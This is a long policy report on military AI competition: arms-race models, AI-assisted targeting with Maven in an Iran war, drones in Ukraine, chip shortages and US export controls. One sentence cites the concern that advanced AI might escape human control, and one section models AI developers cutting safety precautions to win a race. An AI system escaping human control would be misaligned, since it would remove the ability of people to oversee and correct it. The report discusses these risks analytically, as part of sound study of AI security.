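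The overlap between civilian and military AI makes a rival's military build-up look even larger. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) reports that the largest American technology companies spent over $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025. Chinese planners must decide how much of that spending to count as military. Counting even a tenth of it would add $30 billion a year to the apparent American build-up, although most of the companies' customers are civilians. American planners face the same problem with Chinese firms. Bego expects the growing ties between technology companies and armed forces to increase distrust between countries.

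States would also react more strongly to rivals if their leaders believed, rightly or wrongly, that whoever comes first will stay ahead. A state can match a rival's tanks a few years late, but there would be no point in matching its AI late if the leader's advantage were permanent. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's version of the idea, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They doubt that China is yet set on a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Other analysts think that spies would soon erase any lead, and the quick progress of downloadable models is another reason to doubt that a lead would last.

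AI also speeds up decisions, but it's less clear that speed makes a build-up worse. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) added a time lag to Richardson's equations and proved that a race which would otherwise settle down becomes unstable if the lag is too long. For two identical states with m = n = 1 and reaction strength r, the race is stable only if the lag is shorter than π / (2(1 + r)). At r = 0.8 that is 0.87 time units, or about ten months if a unit is a year. With a longer lag, each side overshoots and then corrects too much, and the swings grow. In this model, faster intelligence and procurement would be stabilising. But the result assumes that a state also responds late to its own arms level. If each state knows its own arms at once and only its information about the rival is old, the race settles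 down for any r below 1, however long the lag.

The stronger argument against speed is that officials in a crisis need time to question a warning or call the other side. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that the world survived the Cold War partly because leaders had hours to decide. Richardson's equations describe budgets over years, so they leave out the danger of having too little time to decide.

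Arms race models assume that a state's arms don't become more useful as it acquires more of them. AI may break that assumption, because a state can use good AI to develop better AI. Smith cites work by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator on military technologies with such increasing returns. The competition may then be able to settle at more than one level of arms, and an arms-control agreement could move both sides from a high level to a low one. A state that falls behind would have a reason to stop imitating the leader and look for some other way to hurt it.

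### Racing and safety

A state in a hurry may also test its AI less thoroughly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

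Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds d to the risk of disaster. Gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ / (en), or full safety if this is above 1.

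Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where every team knows the capabilities of all teams. The table uses their formulas with μ = 1, where dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest.

| Chance of disaster at μ = 1 | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
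|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The percentages depend entirely on the choice of μ, but the comparisons between cases are still useful. Lower enmity makes every case safer. More teams make every case in the table more dangerous, although at higher values of μ extra teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability. The best-known result is that information increases the danger, which only partly conflicts with the argument that hidden capabilities make arms races worse. The safest case requires teams that don't know even their own strength, so a government that has tested its own models is in one of the other two columns. In those columns, letting the rival see its capabilities makes no difference at full enmity and reduces the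 risk at half enmity. At higher values of μ, when skill counts for more than risk-taking, it can increase the risk. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 3, the chance of disaster doubles from 15% to 30% if the teams can see each other's capabilities, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

The model's main weakness as an account of military AI is that it assumes a single race with one winner. That assumption fits a race to superintelligence better than a race to put AI in drones. Armed forces field systems every year, and a bad one usually does only local damage. They also value reliability, as Kempkey and colleagues note, and they gain little from fielding a weapon early if it hits their own side.

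### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A state deters a nuclear attack by ensuring that some of its weapons would survive one and could strike back. Russia and China therefore carry some of their missiles on trucks, and all five of the older nuclear powers have missile submarines. These forces survive by being hard to find. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear advanced AI could locate and destroy these forces, or make possible a missile defence that stops every incoming missile. Either would leave the victim unable to strike back.

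On land, a sighting of a mobile launcher quickly goes out of date. Radar satellites can take pictures at night and through cloud, and a vision model can pick out shapes that look like launchers and compare them with earlier pictures. But five minutes after a satellite sees a truck that moves at 50 km/h, the truck could be anywhere in an area of about 55 square kilometres, and after an hour the area grows to about 7,900 square kilometres. AI shortens the time between taking a picture and raising the alarm, but more satellites are needed to shorten the time between pictures.

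Radar and light hardly penetrate seawater, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. A submarine's machinery makes faint, steady tones amid the noise of ships, waves and animals. A neural network trained on recordings may pick out weaker tones than older software can, and combine the readings of many underwater microphones. But it can't recover a sound that never reached a microphone, and navies have spent decades making submarines quieter.

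Even a very good search may not be good enough for an attacker. Suppose the attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each of 100 launchers. On average, ten survive. At 99%, one survives on average, and there is a 63% chance that at least one does, which could mean the loss of a city. Submarines are more vulnerable as a force because there are fewer of them. With four at sea and a 90% chance of destroying each, the attacker destroys all four about two times in three. These calculations treat each search as independent, which overstates the defender's chances because one breakthrough in detection might expose the whole force at once.

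The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite as a sceptic, argues that countermeasures could defeat such searches even if the searcher had superintelligence. The hiding side can use decoys, camouflage, tunnels and jammers, most of which are cheaper than what they defeat. The 1991 Gulf War lends his argument some support. Coalition aircraft flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, but a survey the US Air Force later commissioned could not confirm that they had destroyed a single launcher.

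Newer evidence also shows how hard it is to find things that someone has hidden. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The system has improved greatly since then. Yet Iran could still strike American forces in the region almost nine months into a war in which the United States had hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Iran may have built new weapons in that time, which weakens this evidence.

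The fear could do harm even if Fearon is right. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state which doubts that its weapons would survive an attack may be quick to fire in a crisis. It may also let machines take part in the decision, as the Soviet Union did with its partly automatic "dead hand" launch system. Or it may build more warheads in response to the other side's sensors, which is another example of Richardson's reaction term. China's stockpile grew from about 320 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. But Chinese officials were worried about American missile defences and precise conventional weapons long before anyone worried about AI, so it would be hard to show that AI contributed much to this growth.

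### Ukraine

Other armed forces have seen in Ukraine what cheap AI can do. Radio jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so some Ukrainian drones carry a camera and a small computer that can lock on to a target and follow it without the link. Späth counts more than 200 Ukrainian companies that work on AI-powered drones. In January 2026 a Ukrainian ground robot tracked three Russian soldiers and took them prisoner, and in April the Ukrainian army seized a Russian position using only unmanned machines.

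Ukraine says a person confirms every strike. Späth doubts that this can last, because an operator can't veto a strike when the link is jammed, and has only a fraction of a second to react during a drone's final dive. But not every Ukrainian manufacturer wants more automation. Matviyuk, of the drone maker Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because Russian troops camouflage them.

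Kempkey and colleagues judge that wars like the one in Ukraine probably speed up military competition among the great powers. They point to an exchange of military knowledge among Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Military planners elsewhere can also learn more from a weapon that works in Ukraine than from any laboratory result. Kempkey and colleagues estimate only the direction of the effect on competition, not its size, and add that the risk of war between great powers depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence. Small drones may well favour defence, since they make it dangerous for troops and vehicles to move in the open.

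### Maven in the Iran war

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public account of the present system. Maven now combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. By 2024, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources. Vision models put yellow boxes around possible targets. The user picks one, and the software ranks the aircraft or missiles that could strike it, based on time, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike from the same screen. Officers previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

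In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Language models, in practice Claude, let analysts ask questions in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official at the agency that runs the vision models estimated that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The Pentagon has not published data that could be used to check this estimate.

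The United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. It is hard to work out how much of this was due to AI. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven, while Späth puts it at about twice the opening of the 2003 Iraq war. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range. Planners prepare the first day of a war long in advance, so the later daily rate is probably a better guide to what the software adds.

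Speed did not bring the United States victory in its war with Iran. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers that tried to pass the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory". A rival that studied the war might conclude that Maven is worth copying, which would lead to a race, or that a country can survive it, which would not. Both conclusions seem reasonable.

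### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Klare puts the number at over 170. Most of the dead were children. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door, and officers had set the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

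Accounts of AI's role in the strike differ. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and blamed human error. Klare, however, describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, and EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said officials had ignored repeated warnings, built into the Pentagon's targeting software, to recheck old intelligence, for reasons of "expediency". An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly names old intelligence, cuts to staff working to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for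 Deadly US Strike* (2026), though the headline overstates what the article reports. By late November the Pentagon had still published no findings.

Most of these accounts can be true together. The record was wrong before any AI used it. It then moved quickly through the targeting process, and the people who could have stopped the strike had little time or inclination to check it again. The failure has also strengthened the case for more AI. Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to review, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. This might well have saved the school. It would also let commanders approve targets faster, so a military that adopts AI to fix its errors may end up with less time for judgement.

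### Programmes and money

In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a permanent programme with its own budget line. It has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network, for the 2027 financial year. For 2026, it had requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems of all kinds. It is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. It aims for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November that DefenseScoop reported on in December 2026.

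Bego puts private investment in defence companies at more than $48 billion in 2025, with large sums going to AI and autonomous drones. American and European defence start-ups raised $7.7 billion in venture capital in the first ten months of that year, more than double the total for 2024.

China publishes much less about its military AI. Its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and the armed forces have since shown robot vehicles, drones designed to fly beside fighter jets, and large underwater drones. In October 2025 Reuters described procurement notices and patents in which Chinese military bodies sought to use models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and a military vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that used those models. Reuters also found that the armed forces and their suppliers were still using and looking for Nvidia chips, including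 types the United States had banned from sale to China, though it couldn't tell whether they had bought those chips before the ban. Procurement notices and parades show what a military wants, or wants others to see, but China has not fought a war in which outsiders could watch these systems in use.

### Whether it is an arms race

Smith defines an arms race as an enduring rivalry in which two hostile powers compete to acquire military capability. Russia and Ukraine fit this definition. Each has built jammers to stop the other's drones, and has responded to the other's jammers by building drones that can work without a radio link.

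The United States and China are a harder case. One objection is that most of the build-up isn't military. The $2.3 billion for Maven and its companion is less than 1% of what the largest American technology companies spent on infrastructure in 2025, and those companies were mainly competing with one another for customers. The security analyst Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that military spending on AI was too small a share of defence budgets to count as an arms race. Budgets have grown since then, but so has AI companies' own investment.

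A second objection concerns motive, since in an arms race each side builds largely because the other does. According to SIPRI, China's military spending had risen for thirty years in a row by 2024, so the growth began long before anyone thought AI would decide wars. Spending would rise the same way in a state that was simply getting richer and modernising its forces. No one has yet estimated Richardson's reaction terms for military AI, and doing so would be difficult because budgets are secret and software cannot be counted.

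Other writers accept that there is a race but think there are several different ones. Späth distinguishes the United States and China, which are competing to have the best models, from everyone else, who can get good enough AI without leading. Bego distinguishes three races: to build the most advanced AI, to spread it through the economy, and to find uses for it. China could do well in the second and third while trailing in the first. The researcher Katja Grace objected in 2023 that if advanced AI might escape human control, the winner could lose along with everyone else, unlike in a race to build tanks.

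The word "race" also has practical effects, because leaders who think they are in one have a reason to react more strongly. Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could provoke the race it says it is already in. The evidence supports the term for particular weapons, above all drones. For AI as a whole, the evidence shows two large powers watching and imitating each other, while most of the growth comes from commerce.

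### How much military AI depends on frontier chips

Many AI weapons need very little computing power. A small vision model that finds objects in video needs about 29 billion operations per frame, or about 0.9 trillion a second at 30 frames a second. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a palm-sized computer that sells for about $250, can do some 33 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 260, a sixtieth of the H100's. Computers this small and widely sold easily get past an embargo. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in June 2025 that it had found a Jetson module in a Russian attack drone, although Nvidia had stopped selling to Russia in 2022.

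Maven needs much larger machines, but not many of them. Späth reports that its use in the Iran war peaked at roughly 20 billion tokens a day. With a model that uses 30 billion parameters per token, the work comes to

20 billion × 2 × 30 billion = 1.2 × 10²¹ operations a day,

which about 46 H100s could do at 30% of their 16-bit speed. A leading model may use ten times as many parameters, and writing answers is less efficient than reading, so a cautious estimate might be a hundred times higher. That would still be only about 4,600 chips, when the world had the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s at the end of 2025. China could run something like Maven on less than half of one percent of the chips its companies own.

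Training the model requires frontier compute. A company trained Maven's language model as a commercial product, using a very large number of chips, for reasons mostly unrelated to Iran. A state without such chips has to use downloaded models or train weaker ones. How much this disadvantages it on the battlefield is uncertain. A somewhat older model can probably summarise reports and rank targets nearly as well. The best models may matter more for breaking into enemy networks, planning against an opponent who adapts, and researching new weapons and better AI. Large-scale searches for hidden launchers might also need a great many chips if a capable model had to analyse images of a whole country every few minutes.

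A ban on chip sales would therefore do little to keep AI out of a rival's drones or targeting software. It makes more military sense as a bet on future AI, where a modest lead in training might become a decisive one. This belief in the importance of being first strengthens the arms race and is also the best reason to fight over chips, but the wars in Ukraine and Iran haven't tested it.

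## Why chip supply cannot keep up with demand

The AI that armies and police use today needs few chips, but in 2026 even the richest companies could not buy as many as they wanted. Chipmakers must decide how much to build years before they know how much they will sell. Suppose a firm starts a factory expecting demand to double every year, but it triples every year instead. If the factory takes two years to build, demand will have grown to nine times its starting level and supply to only four times, so demand will be 2.25 times supply. If it takes four years, demand will have grown to 81 times its starting level and supply to 16 times, a ratio of about five. Real shortages are milder, because rising prices drive some buyers away.

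### Factories

An advanced chip factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS is a Washington think tank that wants tight limits on chip sales to China, so its policy advice needs more caution than its manufacturing figures. Much of the construction time goes into the clean rooms, where a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. The cost is also enormous, at $165 billion for the six factories TSMC plans in Arizona.

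Chipmakers were also slow to expand. ChatGPT set off the AI boom at the end of 2022, but TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022. They had good reasons to be careful. During the pandemic, buyers who feared a shortage had ordered the same chips twice, and the firms that expanded to meet those orders were left with idle capacity and heavy losses. Repeated busts have reduced the number of significant memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. When TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, was asked in January 2026 whether AI demand was real, he said he was "also very nervous about it".

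TSMC is expanding faster than ever. It will invest $60–64 billion in 2026 and has nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a report on the company's October earnings call. Its second Arizona factory should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and an extra 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan should follow in the first half of 2028. Until then, TSMC is running its 3-nanometre lines at or above their planned capacity, partly by putting off maintenance. In April, Wei expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027. By October, customers were still raising their orders and he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, 郑 (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

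### Packaging, memory and electricity

Packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, was the tightest limit on chip supply in 2023. TSMC has since added a lot of packaging capacity, but there is still a shortage, which reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast for Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder to supply because it takes three to four times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Nvidia's B300 chip carries 288 gigabytes of it. The same wafer area could have produced roughly 860 to 1,150 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for more than a hundred phones with 8 gigabytes each. Chipmakers used to get more memory from each wafer every few years by shrinking the memory cells, but those gains have stalled over the past decade. The chief executive of SK hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030.

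Electricity was the main limit on computing power in 2024 and 2025. American power plants that opened in 2023 had typically applied for a grid connection nearly five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large transformer at 128 weeks in 2025. But companies can work around a slow grid. Elon Musk's xAI opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024 after 122 days of work, partly by bringing in its own gas turbines. Chipmakers have no similarly quick substitute for a 3-nanometre factory, which helps to explain why chips had become the tighter limit by 2026.

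The limits also affect one another. CNAS notes that a company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, and chipmakers then see less reason to expand. If the power arrives sooner than expected, there aren't enough chips to use it.

### The shortage of 2026

In May 2026 CNAS reported that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for the year, most of it for AI. By late October the first four alone expected to spend $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January, according to company guidance compiled in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). Microsoft had cut its figure by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. TSMC's record investment is about a twelfth of what these four customers and would-be customers are spending.

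Chips normally become cheaper to rent as better ones appear, but in May 2026 an H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier. Memory prices rose far more. Revenue from DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, while the amount of memory shipped grew only about 4%, according to the Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price therefore rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level, and each doubling brought less than 2% more memory. This slightly understates manufacturers' efforts to increase supply, because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses more wafer per bit. One common memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

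The price of ordinary memory has risen even faster than that of HBM. AI agents do much of their work, such as browsing the web, on ordinary processors that use this memory, so data-centre operators now bid against phone and laptop makers for it. Even Nvidia is reducing the memory in next year's flagship chip, according to Epoch AI.

Forecasts for the coming months differ. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise another 10–15% in the fourth quarter, a slow rise for 2026. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect the leading makers to supply 30–50% less for two or three quarters. That is hard to reconcile with rising shipments, unless the sources mean the supply left for customers other than data centres. Sellers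 also benefit when buyers expect a shortage to get worse.

The shortage has hit consumers hardest. Shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20%, though analysts had forecast falls of 13% and 11% for the year. The supply of phone processors will fall nearly 20% in 2026, according to *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026). Chinese phone brands are suffering more than most, and an analyst cited in Wang's *Memory price surge clouds peak season* (2026) expects their fourth-quarter shipments to drop by over 35%. Samsung made a record profit of about $80 billion in the third quarter, mainly from memory, while its phone division lost money.

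The shortage has also affected AI companies. TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, and Anthropic tightened its customers' usage limits at busy hours. Academic researchers are worse off because they cannot outbid companies. Congress gave $30 million for 2026 to the main American programme that provides them with computing power, and CNAS calculates that companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar the programme receives. Prices and the shortfall in phones are better evidence of the shortage than testimony, much of which comes from executives who want investors to believe in endless demand.

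### Huawei's plans and its output

China's shortage is worse. Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026 and 100,000 of a newer type, according to anonymous sources in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. The figure of 1.6 million often given for the same plan counts dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip. Each 910C has two, and the newer type was to have four.

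| Huawei's AI chips in 2026 | Plan, as Gulf News reported it in 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 910C | 600,000 | 430,000 |
| Newer types | 100,000 | 1,070,000 |
| Total | 700,000 | 1.5 million |

Huawei seems to have made twice as many chips as it planned, but 750,000 of them are 950PRs, which probably lack high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The 950PR uses slower memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity, so it is poorly suited to work that depends on reading memory quickly. The estimate is also uncertain, because no one outside Huawei has counted the chips and the 950PR figure comes from a press report of what Huawei planned to ship.

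Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for the 5.9 million chips it expects from Nvidia. Huawei's output is limited mainly by the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Under generous assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, still well short of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

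Forecasts of Chinese production have been too low before. In mid-2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, said Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates that it made 800,000, many of them with foreign parts.

Huawei admitted at its September conference that supply cannot keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). In *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), The Straits Times reports that the company has also raised the price of its 950DT chip, which does have fast memory, by 60%. DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 950DTs for one data centre in Inner Mongolia, about half of the number that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei's smaller rival Cambricon aimed for 500,000 chips in 2026, but *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*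 (Tom's Hardware) cites as obstacles the same shortage of high-bandwidth memory and the high share of faulty chips at SMIC, the foundry that both companies use.

American chips would therefore add greatly to China's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Each chip sold to China would also leave less supply for American and allied buyers, according to CNAS, because the H200 competes with newer chips for wafers, memory and packaging. When H200 sales to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved the chip's TSMC capacity to its next generation, which American firms had already ordered. The trade-off isn't exactly one for one, because the newer chips use a more advanced process. But a US rule of January 2026 addresses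 it by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China take nothing from American customers, though CNAS doubts that anyone can credibly do so.

When chips are plentiful, a ban on exports to a rival costs the seller revenue. During a shortage, the seller loses little because it can find another customer within weeks, while the rival cannot find another supplier.

### The share that armed forces use

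Nobody has published a measurement of how much of the world's AI computing power goes to armed forces and security services, but some rough limits are possible. The largest publicly known military computer is probably El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which simulates nuclear weapons. It has 44,544 AMD chips, each about as powerful as an H100. The cautious estimate for Maven in the Iran war was 4,600 H100s. Together they equal about 0.25% of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that existed at the end of 2025.

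Military spending on computing also appears small compared with commercial investment. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, which it awarded to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022, is worth up to $9 billion through 2028. Even if the Pentagon used all of it, it would spend about $1.6 billion a year, or 0.2% of what the four largest spenders are investing in 2026. These figures exclude intelligence agencies' separate contracts, some of which are secret.

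Military and security uses probably take up less than 1% of the world's computing power. Secrecy may hide some of it, but even if the true Western figure were ten times El Capitan and Maven combined, and China's security services used half of all the computing power that Chinese companies own, the total would be about 5%. Commercial demand causes most of the scarcity, and if every army gave up its AI chips, companies would absorb them within weeks.

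Armed forces are also unlikely to run short of chips. American law lets the Pentagon put its orders ahead of commercial ones, and the Chinese government can direct its companies to put military orders first. Governments care about the shortage mainly because they expect computing power to be valuable to them later.

### The "AI sovereignty" diagram

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes how shortages like these could lead one state to obstruct another. It uses a causal loop diagram, in which arrows run from each quantity to those it affects, and a closed circle of arrows is a feedback loop. The diagram starts with a cabinet of AI servers, which needs accelerators, electricity and water. These cabinets fill data centres, whose combined capacity is a country's total computing power. Training new models also takes skilled workers and data. Clancy and Naugle assume that total computing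 power determines how much national power a state gets from AI.

For each input, growing use creates scarcity, which prompts investment that adds capacity after a delay. If the capacity comes too late, the scarcity eliminates some of the demand and growth stops. If it comes in time, demand grows again until the next shortage. The delays differ between inputs, so growth in a country with plenty of chips can still stall for lack of power or water. The country can keep growing for a while by using foreign models, data centres and engineers.

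Clancy and Naugle then add a rival. At first, each state only reacts to the other's AI power by building up its own, much as in Richardson's equations. But when a state starts to relieve its own shortages, for example by building power stations or training engineers, its rival has a reason to obstruct it, because the rival can gain an advantage by keeping those shortages in place. It can use economic pressure, cyberattacks, propaganda that stirs up local opposition to data centres, or force. The diagram also suggests that a rival would target scarce inputs that take years to replace, because losing them does lasting harm, while losing something the other side has to spare does little.

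The diagram is a set of hypotheses. It has no equations and isn't fitted to data, its growth curves are sketches, and Clancy and Naugle call it preliminary and leave simulation to future work. It therefore can't show how strong the reason to obstruct is, or whether it outweighs the consequences of being caught. Clancy and Naugle also assume that AI will become an instrument of national power and that states may use diplomatic, economic and military means to control access to it, so the diagram isn't evidence that states will do so. It also leaves out efficiency gains, which could relieve a shortage without any increase in supply.

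### Europe's gigafactories

A state that fears being cut off can try to keep computing power within its borders. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four or five "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in November 2026 that Europe now plans seven, for about €30 billion. European companies could rent the same computing power from American firms, but European governments worry about who controls it. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court, but the story alarmed officials across Europe.

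Access to chips has also become a diplomatic matter. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that letting a country have hundreds of thousands of advanced chips is closer to an agreement on military bases than to an ordinary export licence. When the United States considered letting the United Arab Emirates import at least 500,000 advanced chips a year, the talks covered where the chips would be located and who would operate them.

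The gigafactories would give Europe only part of the independence it wants. Like China, Europe would keep the chips it already had if Washington stopped sales, but would still need Nvidia and TSMC for the next generation. Clancy and Naugle compare Europe to an air force that buys its aircraft abroad and always depends on the supplier.

For now the plan mostly adds to the demand for chips. Seven sites with 100,000 chips each would need 700,000, about 12% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. At roughly $40,000 each, the chips would cost $28 billion, which leaves little of the budget for buildings and power. Some of them would replace chips that Europeans now rent from American companies, so the net increase in demand is smaller. The whole programme also costs only about a twentieth of what the four largest American companies are investing in a single year. The effect would be greater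 if many governments did the same before the new factories open in 2027 and 2028. CNAS warns that without joint planning, governments could all focus on the same bottlenecks and neglect less visible materials earlier in the supply chain.

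## How US chip controls work and how they are evaded

The United States began restricting AI chip sales to China in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT appeared and well before chips ran short. It has changed the rules nearly every year since. Each version must define which chips are too powerful to sell and who counts as a Chinese buyer, and companies have kept finding chips and buyers that the definitions didn't cover.

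### From the A800 to the AI Diffusion Rule

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached both the equivalent of a TPP of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Nvidia slowed the chip's links to 400 gigabytes a second, kept its computing speed the same, and sold it in China as the A800. It later sold an H100 with slowed links there as the H800. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model that first brought it wide attention, on 2,048 H800s.

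The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended these sales by dropping the link-speed test. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H100's, but read its memory faster than the H100. It was therefore poor at training models but good at running them. The US stopped H20 sales in April 2025, then let them resume that summer in return for 15% of the revenue.

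Under the 2023 update, exporters have also needed a licence since 17 November 2023 to send advanced chips to any firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the firm itself is. Without this rule, a Chinese company could have set up a subsidiary in Malaysia and ordered from there.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to extend chip controls to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, let 18 close allies buy almost freely and capped sales to most other countries. A typical country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s (790 million TPP) in total through 2027. The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of the most advanced private models. Chipmakers and friendly governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration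 announced it would not enforce the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not repeal it for another 18 months, however, and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied. As late as May 2026, BIS had to confirm in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad had never lapsed.

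### The January 2026 rule

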